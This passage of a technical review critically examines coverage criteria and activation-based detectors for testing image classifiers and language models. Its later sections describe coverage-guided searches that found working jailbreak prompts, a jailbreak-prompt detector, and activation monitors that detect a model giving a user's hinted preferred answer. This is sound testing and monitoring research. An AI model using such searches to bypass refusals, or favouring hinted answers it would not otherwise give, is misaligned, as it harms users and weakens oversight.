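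In one example, Byun and colleagues encoded each image of a digit as two numbers and divided each number's range into ten sections, giving 100 possible combinations. They left all 2s and 6s out of a small test suite, and the 45 digits they encoded reached 34 of the combinations. When they turned some of the missing combinations back into images, they got 2s and 6s, and also a 0 in an unusual style. Being able to see these images is a practical advantage over neuron coverage, because an inactive neuron doesn't show the tester what kind of image is missing.

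The number of combinations grows very quickly. With 63 numbers and 20 sections each, there are more than 10^81. Byun and colleagues kept the total manageable by using only seven numbers. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, instead count combinations of a few numbers at a time. Their method, input distribution coverage (IDC), works as follows:

1. Discard any test image that looks too unlike the training data.
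2. Encode the remaining images, and ignore any number in the code that hardly varies from image to image.
3. Discard codes that are unusually close to the centre of the distribution or far from it. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to keep, for example 99.99%.
4. Divide each number into sections that are equally likely under the bell-shaped distribution.
5. Count the combinations of t sections that the suite has reached, and divide by the number that are possible within the limits from step 3.

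With t set to 1, the four digits above reach five of the six single sections (thin, thick, left, upright and right), so coverage is 83%. Dola and colleagues give an example with four small pictures of white shapes. Step 1 removes one of them because it is entirely black. The code has five useful numbers with four sections each, for a total of 20. The other three pictures reach 11 of these sections, or 55%, and two more well-chosen pictures would reach the rest.

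Neither criterion uses the tested network, so a suite gets the same score on LeNet-1 as on LeNet-5. This saves work for a team that retrains its network every day. But the score can't reflect a weakness that only one of the networks has, so activations might add information.

*TEASMA* (2023), which proposes a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, points out that white-box coverage criteria also count inputs unlike the training data, while IDC filters them out. The filter stops meaningless images from inflating IDC's score, but it might also reject a photograph taken in unusually thick fog, even though a car could encounter such fog.

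### Experiments with input distribution coverage

Dola and colleagues first tested whether IDC responds to the variety of images or just to their number. They used images of simple shapes whose size, position and rotation are known exactly. In one comparison, they started with shapes of two sizes, which gave a typical coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

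In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding new kinds of image raised coverage more than adding a much larger number of familiar ones. The main exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The results are good evidence that IDC measures variety, at least on images with a few clear properties.

The evidence on errors is much weaker. Dola and colleagues built series of 20 test suites and reported Spearman correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of misclassified images. But each suite contained all the images of the one before, so coverage and the number of errors could never fall along the series. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it had to be close to 1, and the number of images in each suite would have correlated with errors just as well.

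They also compared IDC with neuron coverage, its finer versions and surprise adequacy, using images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepTest. They report that IDC was more sensitive to differences between the tests. A sensitive score may help guide a test generator, but the comparison doesn't show that it leads to more faults. None of the study's six research questions is about whether black-box and white-box coverage lead testers to different faults.

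IDC takes longer to run than its simple counting suggests. On 10,000 MNIST images, the filter took over two hours and everything else took about five seconds. A faster filter reduced the total time on CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later turned the method into a test generator that looks for rare combinations of latent features, and reported that it produced more varied tests than existing tools.

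### Adding coverage to confidence scores

Byun and colleagues came closer to an equal-effort test. They trained three networks to classify digits, three to classify small colour photographs and three to steer. For each task they assembled a pool of 55,000 to 90,500 images, including corrupted ones for the two classification tasks. They then went through each pool and kept an image only if it raised the chosen coverage score, up to 10,000 images.

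They did this once in random order and once starting with the images on which the network was least certain. For classifiers, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the confidence scores, which is highest when the scores are equal and requires only the network's outputs. They also selected the most uncertain images without using coverage.

The table shows the failures found on the six classifiers as a percentage of the 10,000 planned images. Random selection found about 11%. "Best white-box" is the best of nine versions of neuron coverage (NC), k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and surprise coverage. The MCC figure is the better of two settings.

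| Data and network | MCC | Best white-box | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and MCC | Uncertainty and best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 7.1 | 20.7 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 30.6 |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 7.7 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 24.7 | 29.5 |
| MNIST, ResNet-32 | 7.7 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 28.9 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 11.7 | 11.4 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.4 | 15.5 | 37.2 | 34.7 | 36.0 |
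| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

Surprise coverage was the best white-box criterion on all six networks when used alone. But uncertainty alone found more failures than uncertainty combined with a white-box criterion in all 54 pairings of a classifier and a criterion.

This counts against using coverage to find more failures, but the experiment put the combinations at a disadvantage in two ways. The selection discarded any image that added no coverage, even if the network was very uncertain about it, and so moved on to images less likely to fail. Some selections also seem to have stopped well short of 10,000 images because no remaining image would raise coverage. On the MNIST LeNet, NC with a threshold of 1.5 found failures equal to only 0.1% of the budget, although Byun and colleagues write that most criteria did better than random selection for the images they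 picked. A fairer combination would have used the leftover budget for the images the network was most uncertain about.

Byun and colleagues also counted failures rather than faults, and they didn't group the failures or report which ones the methods shared. A coverage rule that throws out similar images should reduce the number of failures, but the results can't rule out that it still increases the number of different causes.

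Their retraining results offer some indirect evidence. They retrained each network on 1,000 selected images and tested it on the part of the pool they had held back. On all three ResNets, some combinations of uncertainty and white-box coverage worked better than either alone. For steering, the ResNet's average error was 0.050 after retraining on images selected by uncertainty, 0.046 by KMNC and 0.041 by both. None of the other six networks showed such a gain from a white-box criterion.

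This is the most encouraging result for combining the two kinds of information, since the number of images was the same each time. But the differences are small, and another training run might change them. The classifier figures are also puzzling. The CIFAR-10 LeNet was 69% accurate on the ordinary test set, yet its accuracy after retraining is 93.7% for all 24 ways of choosing images. For steering, the uncertainty measure isn't strictly black-box, because it requires running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off.

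When used without uncertainty, MCC did much better on steering than on classification. On steering, it found failures equal to 40% to 65% of the budget, compared with 20% to 35% for the best white-box criterion and about 17% for random selection. The steering images in the pool came from different conditions than the training images, which gave an advantage to a criterion that favors unfamiliar inputs.

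Byun and colleagues say MCC complements white-box criteria, mainly because its suites were better balanced. On steering, the mix of angles in these suites was closer to that in the training data. But on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, when selection started with uncertain images, surprise coverage and KMNC both balanced the classes better than MCC did. They suggest combining MCC, white-box coverage and uncertainty, but they did not test all three together.

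### Structural and non-structural coverage

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, by Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and colleagues, is more favourable to coverage than earlier work such as *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. It concludes that "structural" and "non-structural" coverage are complementary. Structural coverage counts which neurons or sections a suite has reached. Non-structural coverage is the two forms of surprise coverage, LSC and DSC, which Yan's team computed from the activations of the last hidden layer. Both kinds are white-box, so the finding can't show that white-box and black-box testing complement each other.

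The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, they built 500 suites of 800 inputs for each network and attack, with all classes present and a share of errors between 0% and 70%. They then correlated coverage with the share of errors. In the second, they kept the share of errors at 50% and varied the number of classes. The third repeated the first with inputs from only a tenth of the classes. The table shows the Spearman correlations for LeNet-5 on MNIST, with adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

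| Criterion | Errors, all classes | Number of classes | Errors, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| KMNC | −0.94 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Importance-driven coverage | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| NBC | −0.30 | 0.75 | −0.43 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | −0.37 | 0.81 | −0.43 |
| LSC | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| DSC | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

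Surprise coverage rose with the share of errors, and the first four criteria rose with the number of classes. Yan's team explains the last column by which neurons misclassified images activate. A 4 that the network mistakes for a 9 activates neurons that usually respond to 9s. This adds coverage if the suite contains only 4s, but not if it already contains plenty of 9s.

KMNC fell as errors became more common because the misclassified images produced activations concentrated in the sections near the ends of each neuron's range. The researchers also ran the control that *DeepGauge* lacked, using ordinary images in place of adversarial ones. Adding 5,000 ordinary digits to a suite of 5,000 raised KMNC from 61.5% to 68.8%, while adding 5,000 adversarial digits raised it only to 65.9%.

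The criteria do differ in the ways the table shows, but a tester could get much of the same information without looking at activations. MNIST has ten classes, so a suite that covers a tenth of them contains only one digit. If every image shows a 4, the number of failures is exactly the number of outputs that aren't 4. A tester who generates images from labelled seeds also already knows how many classes the seeds include.

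The strong results for surprise coverage also depend on adversarial inputs. The first version of the study, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, included suites of natural inputs only. The table compares the correlations between LSC and the share of errors in suites of 1,000 inputs:

| Task and network | With adversarial inputs | Natural inputs only |
|---|---|---|
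| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Small photographs, ResNet-20 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Steering, Dave | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Across seven criteria and nine networks, no correlation on natural inputs reached 0.4. The researchers attribute this to the small number of natural errors, which left the suites with very similar error rates. This explanation is reasonable, since the LeNet-5 had an accuracy of 98.7% and a suite of 1,000 digits therefore contained only about 13 errors. But it also means the high correlations come from suites whose error counts differed far more than those of a tester's ordinary suites would. In the final version, the counts ranged from 0 to 560.

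Yan's team proposed a way to combine the two kinds of coverage. The tester would first use structural coverage to generate errors from the seeds of each class separately. Once these errors were varied enough, the tester would use them as seeds for a search guided by surprise coverage. The team tried only part of the first step, using NC to generate digits from 200 seeds, and found more errors when the seeds came from fewer classes. They counted every wrong output as an error without checking whether several had the same cause.

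### Why low correlation is not enough

Yan's team inferred that the criteria are complementary because they correlate with different things. A related argument is that two scores that hardly correlate with each other must each contain information the other lacks. In a sense they do, but that information may have nothing to do with faults. For example, a random number assigned to each test suite would be uncorrelated with every other score but useless for testing.

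Suppose one score has a correlation of a with the number of faults, another has a correlation of b, and the two have a correlation of c with each other. The best weighted sum of the two scores has a correlation of R with faults:

R² = (a² + b² − 2 × a × b × c) / (1 − c²)

This formula is for ordinary Pearson correlations, but it gives a rough estimate for rank correlations. In the earlier comparison on natural images, geometric diversity had an average correlation of 0.31 with faults and KMNC one of 0.13, and their correlation with each other was 0.19. With these numbers, the formula gives an R of 0.32, so adding KMNC to geometric diversity would raise R by only about 0.01, even though the two are nearly independent.

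If KMNC's correlation with faults were 0.30, R would be about 0.40, and combining the two scores might be worth the extra work. A low correlation between two scores helps only if both also predict faults.

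## Internal activations in testing language models

Most experiments on neuron coverage have used image classifiers, which take an image of fixed size and return one label. Language models process and generate text of varying length, and even small ones have far more neurons than LeNet-5. Some researchers have applied the existing coverage criteria to these models. Others have trained detectors to flag individual errors, using the activations that accompany right and wrong outputs.

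### Neurons, tokens and correct answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both layers as neurons, along with some of the layers' intermediate values. By this definition, Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 745,000 neurons, based on its published layer sizes.

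Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a text of 100 tokens produces about 75 million numbers. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all the tokens. This reduces noise and computing time, but an average can hide high activations on a few tokens. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token of a 20-token text and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.25, so it does not count as covered at a threshold of 0.5. Zhou, Li and colleagues measure activations only at the last token of the prompt in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024). In the models they study, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

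KMNC, NBC and SNAC take a great deal of computing resources to apply to language models because they depend on each neuron's range on the training data. Zhou and colleagues left these criteria out because they needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for just 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. Ren and colleagues included them, using models fine-tuned for specific tasks, but acknowledge that there is no established rule for how much data testers should use to set the ranges.

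It is also harder to tell whether an output is wrong. A film review is either positive or negative, but a news article has many good summaries. Testers can compare a summary with a reference text, ask another model to judge it, or test only for behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as complying with a request that the model should refuse. Each method is sometimes wrong. BLEU, a common score for translations, measures how many word sequences the output shares with a reference, so a correct translation in different words can score badly.

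### Erroneous text against noisy text

Ren and colleagues tested whether texts that cause errors raise coverage more than texts with harmless changes. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. The "noisy" set had small changes to letters or words that left the model's answer unchanged, while the adversarial set had similar changes that made the answer wrong. They then measured how much each set raised coverage when added to the original texts.

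The table shows the rise in percentage points for four criteria, first with noisy texts and then with adversarial ones. Encoder models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder models such as Llama-2 predict one token at a time, and T5 combines the two designs.

| Criterion | Decoder | Encoder | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 → 4.1 | 2.4 → 2.6 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 → 4.2 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 4.2 → 4.4 |
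| SNAC | 21.8 → 22.6 | 19.4 → 20.1 | 20.6 → 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues summarise the average difference as 0.32 percentage points of coverage, but elsewhere they give 0.28. Their printed results for all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and type of model average 0.23. On any of these figures, the effect of the errors is tiny compared with that of the noisy texts alone, which raised coverage by about 4.6 points.

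The difference is probably not due to chance alone, since 16 of the 26 comparisons with a reported significance level were significant. The main exception to the small effect is NC on decoder models, which rose about twice as much for adversarial texts as for noisy ones, possibly because the adversarial texts contained more changes.

The large rises in SNAC may mostly reflect the larger number of texts. SNAC is the share of neurons that exceed their training maximum, and the 5,000 original texts already gave a score of 45% on Llama-2. If the test and training texts were alike, each text would be equally likely to produce a neuron's highest activation, and a score of 45% would mean that the training maximums came from only about 6,000 texts. Adding 5,000 more ordinary texts would then be expected to raise SNAC to 62%. The three adversarial sets raised it to 62–68%.

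### Diversity and test generation

Coverage responded much more clearly to variety. Ren and colleagues first compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites made by slightly altering a small number of them, one of the same size and one larger. They expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller altered suite lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations on classification tasks. With translation and summarisation included, the total was 44 of 55, though the paper prints 56.

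The larger altered suite's place in this order is questionable, as with the noise suites used to validate NLC. Comparing only the two suites of equal size avoids this problem. On classification, the original texts scored higher in 30 of 33 combinations and tied in the other three, where coverage was already close to its maximum.

A second experiment varied the number of classes. One suite had 2,500 texts from a single class, another had 5,000 from that class, and a third had 2,500 from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. However, the suites contained only texts that the model had classified correctly, so a tester could have measured the balance of classes perfectly by counting the model's answers.

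Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept the altered texts that raised coverage and altered them again.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts among 10,000 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
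| NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract gives the improvement as 4.56% and the introduction as 3.35%. The results match the abstract, with a rise of 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%, but only when all three criteria guide the fuzzer. NC alone added 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. On translation and summarisation, random changes lowered BLEU by 7.11%, and changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%.

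The combined guidance found 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did from the same number of attempts. It would also find more in the same amount of time only if each attempt took less than 1.29 times as long as an attempt with random changes. This can't be checked because the time for random changes is not reported.

Repeated changes may also explain part of the gain. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided fuzzer altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could also alter texts that had already been altered. A model is more likely to give a different answer after three changes to a text than after one, and the correct answer is also more likely to have changed. A fairer control would have chosen texts for further alteration at random, or by how much the model's confidence had fallen.

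### Coverage and jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce harmful content that it would normally refuse to write. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such prompts raise coverage in four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and replaced 500 of them with prompts of another kind. The table shows the average change in NC, relative to the original suite:

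| Replacement prompts | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts | +10.7% | −0.5% |

The suites are the same size, so the jailbreak prompts themselves must cause the rise in the attention layers. But the plainly worded harmful requests hardly changed coverage, and NC also rose on the two models without safety training, which had no refusals to bypass. NC may therefore have responded to the unusual form of jailbreak prompts, which a tester can see by reading them. Zhou and colleagues suggest this explanation for the models without safety training.

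They also trained a small network to detect individual jailbreak prompts from the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer, which gives 12 numbers per prompt for the smallest model. The training set contained 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreak prompts. The detector's average accuracy over six test sets was 95.23% on OPT-125M, 93.92% on Llama-2 and 91.69% on Pythia-12B. The 93.61% in the abstract is the mean of these three figures.

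The best of six competing methods reached 58%, 77% and 48% on the same models. Some of these methods did not use activations. One measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict, and others relied on the model's responses. The only competing method that learned from the 5,000 labelled prompts was a clustering method, which also used internal states. The 93.61% therefore shows that the neuron counts contain useful information, but an ordinary text classifier trained on the same prompts might have done just as well.

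False alarms would also be a problem. The detector wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of ordinary prompts from the source used to train it, and 5% to 18% of ordinary questions from another source. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a false alarm rate of 3% would produce about 30 false alarms for every jailbreak.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small search for new jailbreak prompts, starting from only five. Coverage guidance found 32 that worked, compared with 12 for random selection. They did not test a search guided by the model's outputs.

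### What labelled training can use

Coverage treats all neurons as equally important and ignores which of them are active on wrong answers. Suppose two neurons have activations of (0.9, 0.1) on correct answers and (0.1, 0.9) on wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.5, every answer activates exactly one neuron, so counting active neurons can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Neuron coverage (NC) doesn't help either, because one correct and one wrong answer together cover both neurons, and further wrong answers don't increase it.

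A linear probe, the simplest trained detector, gives each neuron its own weight:

Score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + b

Here each a is an activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With weights of −1 and +1 and b at zero, correct answers score −0.8 and wrong answers score +0.8. The detector by Zhou and colleagues falls between the two approaches because its inputs are only counts, but it learns from labels how to combine them.

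Labels help because activations vary with the topic, length and wording of a text as well as with errors. A measure of spread or coverage responds to all of this variation, while training on labels can pick out the part that correlates with errors, even if that part is small.

Before a detector can be trained on activations, someone has to find and label errors, which is what testers hope coverage will help them do. The detector may also miss kinds of error that were absent from its training data, or learn a shortcut that works only on similar data. If it beats an untrained output score, the labels may explain the advantage rather than the activations. To measure how much activations improve detection, experimenters would need to train a detector on outputs with the same labels, then add activations.

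### Hallucination detection by level of access

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the source material does not support. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets covering questions, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. All the detectors checked the same answers from the same models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled which answers were hallucinations, using reference answers.

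The benchmark reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Chance is 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The table shows average results for seven of the detectors on question answering:

| Detector | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | Agreement between repeated answers | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
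| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | Probability that the model calls its answer false | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| EigenScore | Consistency of activations across repeated answers | 62.0 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| SAPLMA | Activations, trained on labels | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND | Activations, with unsupervised training | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
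| ICR Probe | A trained probe on changes between layers | 60.7 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.3 |

Access to activations did not help on its own. EigenScore, which needs no training, did worse than perplexity on all four models. SAPLMA and MIND, which are trained, did much better, but ICR Probe did poorly despite being trained. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used only text averaged 66.1% over all tasks, compared with 66.5% for those that used probabilities and 65.9% for those that used internal information.

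Comparing the best detectors gives a different result from comparing the averages. On question answering, the best white-box detector beat the best output-based one by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. But on multilingual questions with Llama-3.2-3B, the best output-based detector scored 80.3% and the best white-box detector scored 75.1%.

Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. The supervised white-box detectors could therefore learn from labelled examples of the same task, while the output-based detectors did not. This training may explain part of the white-box detectors' lead of 4 to 7 points.

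White-box detection can take less computation than black-box detection here, unlike most of the coverage methods for image classifiers. A black-box detector that compares repeated answers needs the model to answer each question several times, five in this benchmark. A probe can reuse activations that the model computes anyway while writing its answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through an online service usually don't provide.

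### Word position as a shortcut

Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image, sometimes describe objects that are not in the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores for detecting these objects. Two use only the model's output probabilities, and five use attention patterns or other internal states. None needs training, so the comparison doesn't have the imbalance in *OpenHalDet*.

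They measured performance with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Flagging more objects raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of objects that are hallucinations.

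Chen and colleagues tested where the hallucinations came from by giving the model its own caption with a blank grey image. If the model still predicted the same wrong object, they classed the hallucination as language-based, because the preceding words were enough to produce it. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the white-box scores outperformed the output-based ones by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC on these hallucinations. The white-box scores had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that depended on the image, and the output-based scores outperformed some of them by up to 0.11.

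Much of the white-box advantage may come from a word's position, which is visible in the output. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, possibly because the model infers them from objects it has already mentioned. Chen and colleagues therefore scored words by their position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length reached an AUPRC of 0.563, compared with 0.544 for the best white-box score and 0.451 for the best other output-based score.

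The researchers tested whether the internal scores depended on position by changing the sentences before an object in the caption. Deleting those sentences removed information and moved the object earlier, while replacing them with uninformative text removed the information but left the object in roughly the same place. Comparing the two effects indicates how much is due to position alone. For the two attention-based scores, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions and both scores fell to near chance.

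Different scores still contained some different information. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on several scores at once, starting with position and adding one group at a time:

| Scores included | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Plus two attention-based scores | 0.53 |
| Plus two scores comparing internal representations | 0.61 |
| Plus one score based on the image representation | 0.66 |
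| Plus two output-based scores | 0.71 |

The last step is good evidence that outputs add something to internal information, because every combination used the same labels. To test more directly whether internal information adds something to outputs, the experiment could have started with position and the output-based scores and then added the internal ones.

### Original computations and replayed transcripts

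A monitor that reads a model's activations might use traces of how the model reached its answer, or it might use the activations only to understand the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They gave models questions with two possible answers and a hint about which one the user preferred. They kept the cases where the model gave the preferred answer, and trained monitors to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

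The monitors could read the model's stored internal states from the whole conversation. Some were trained on the original states. Others were trained on states that the same model produced while reading a paraphrase, a copy of the conversation in a single message, or an exact replay with an extra instruction at the start. A simple comparison score, the answer margin, used only the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two answers. The table shows AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1:

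| Source of information | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with extra instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original states | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original states were always best, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. The alternatives also used activations, so this gap does not measure the advantage of white-box over black-box monitoring. The answer margin is a closer comparison because it uses only outputs. It needs no training, yet it came within 0.01 to 0.05 of the best monitor.

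All the methods scored below their averages on conversations where paraphrasing the question changed whether the model would have given the preferred answer without the hint. The answer margin dropped sharply, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other conversations. Monitors trained on the original states did best on these harder cases for all four models, often by a large amount. Internal information may therefore be most useful when a model's decision is sensitive to small differences in wording.

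Oldfield and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2026 in which predictors that used activations did not consistently beat those that used only text. Their own experiments cover single-token answers with no written reasoning, so longer tasks could give different results.

Before release, a tester can often run the model again without the hint instead of relying on a prediction, which is how the researchers obtained their labels. A monitor is more useful once people are using the model, when nobody knows which part of a conversation to remove.

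### Concepts as units of coverage

Single neurons are poor units of coverage partly because they often don't correspond to one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, and use a language model to label it, for example as football news or requests for more information.

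Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these concepts to look for gaps in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. For each question, they add up a concept's activation over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens. They then add up the results for the whole benchmark:

Coverage of a concept = (its total activation) / (average total activation of all concepts)

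If three concepts have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their coverage scores are 2, 1 and 0. The third concept is missing, and unlike an inactive neuron, it has a label, which the tester can use to decide what kind of question to add.

A second score estimates how well the model does on questions that involve the concept:

Performance on a concept = (sum of each question's result × the concept's activation on it) / (sum of the activations)

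If the concept's activation is 3 on a question the model answers correctly and 1 on a question it answers wrongly, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and ten benchmarks. They found that 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten, including several about an assistant explaining its limits. Nine of the ten benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Many of those gaps are harmless, because a mathematics test doesn't need questions about cooking. Others look more serious. For example, AGIEval, a reasoning benchmark, lacked a concept labelled as the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

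The scores changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The overall pattern was also similar when they described the questions using the activations and autoencoder of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, so the useful activations did not have to come from the model under test. This version needs only the tested model's answers and, like geometric diversity, takes its features from a separate network.

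A concept missing from a benchmark is untested, but the model may still handle it well. The researchers suggest writing new questions to fill these gaps. Testers could then compare the failures those questions reveal with the failures from an equal number of randomly chosen questions. A low performance score for a concept means that the model tends to fail on questions where the concept is active, but something else in those questions may cause the failures.

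The method can't detect that a benchmark is missing a concept if the autoencoder never learned that concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that autoencoders are less reliable at recovering concepts that were rare or absent in their training data. An unusual topic could therefore be missing from both the benchmark and the list of concepts used to check it.

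*Less is Enough* (2026) argues that autoencoder features measure coverage more exactly than clusters of similar texts do. If a cluster contains texts about both refunds and deliveries, one question about refunds makes the whole cluster count as covered, even if no question involves deliveries. But the paper's proof defines correct coverage in terms of the autoencoder's features, so clusters can at best match that standard. The proof doesn't show whether either measure helps testers find more of a model's faults.
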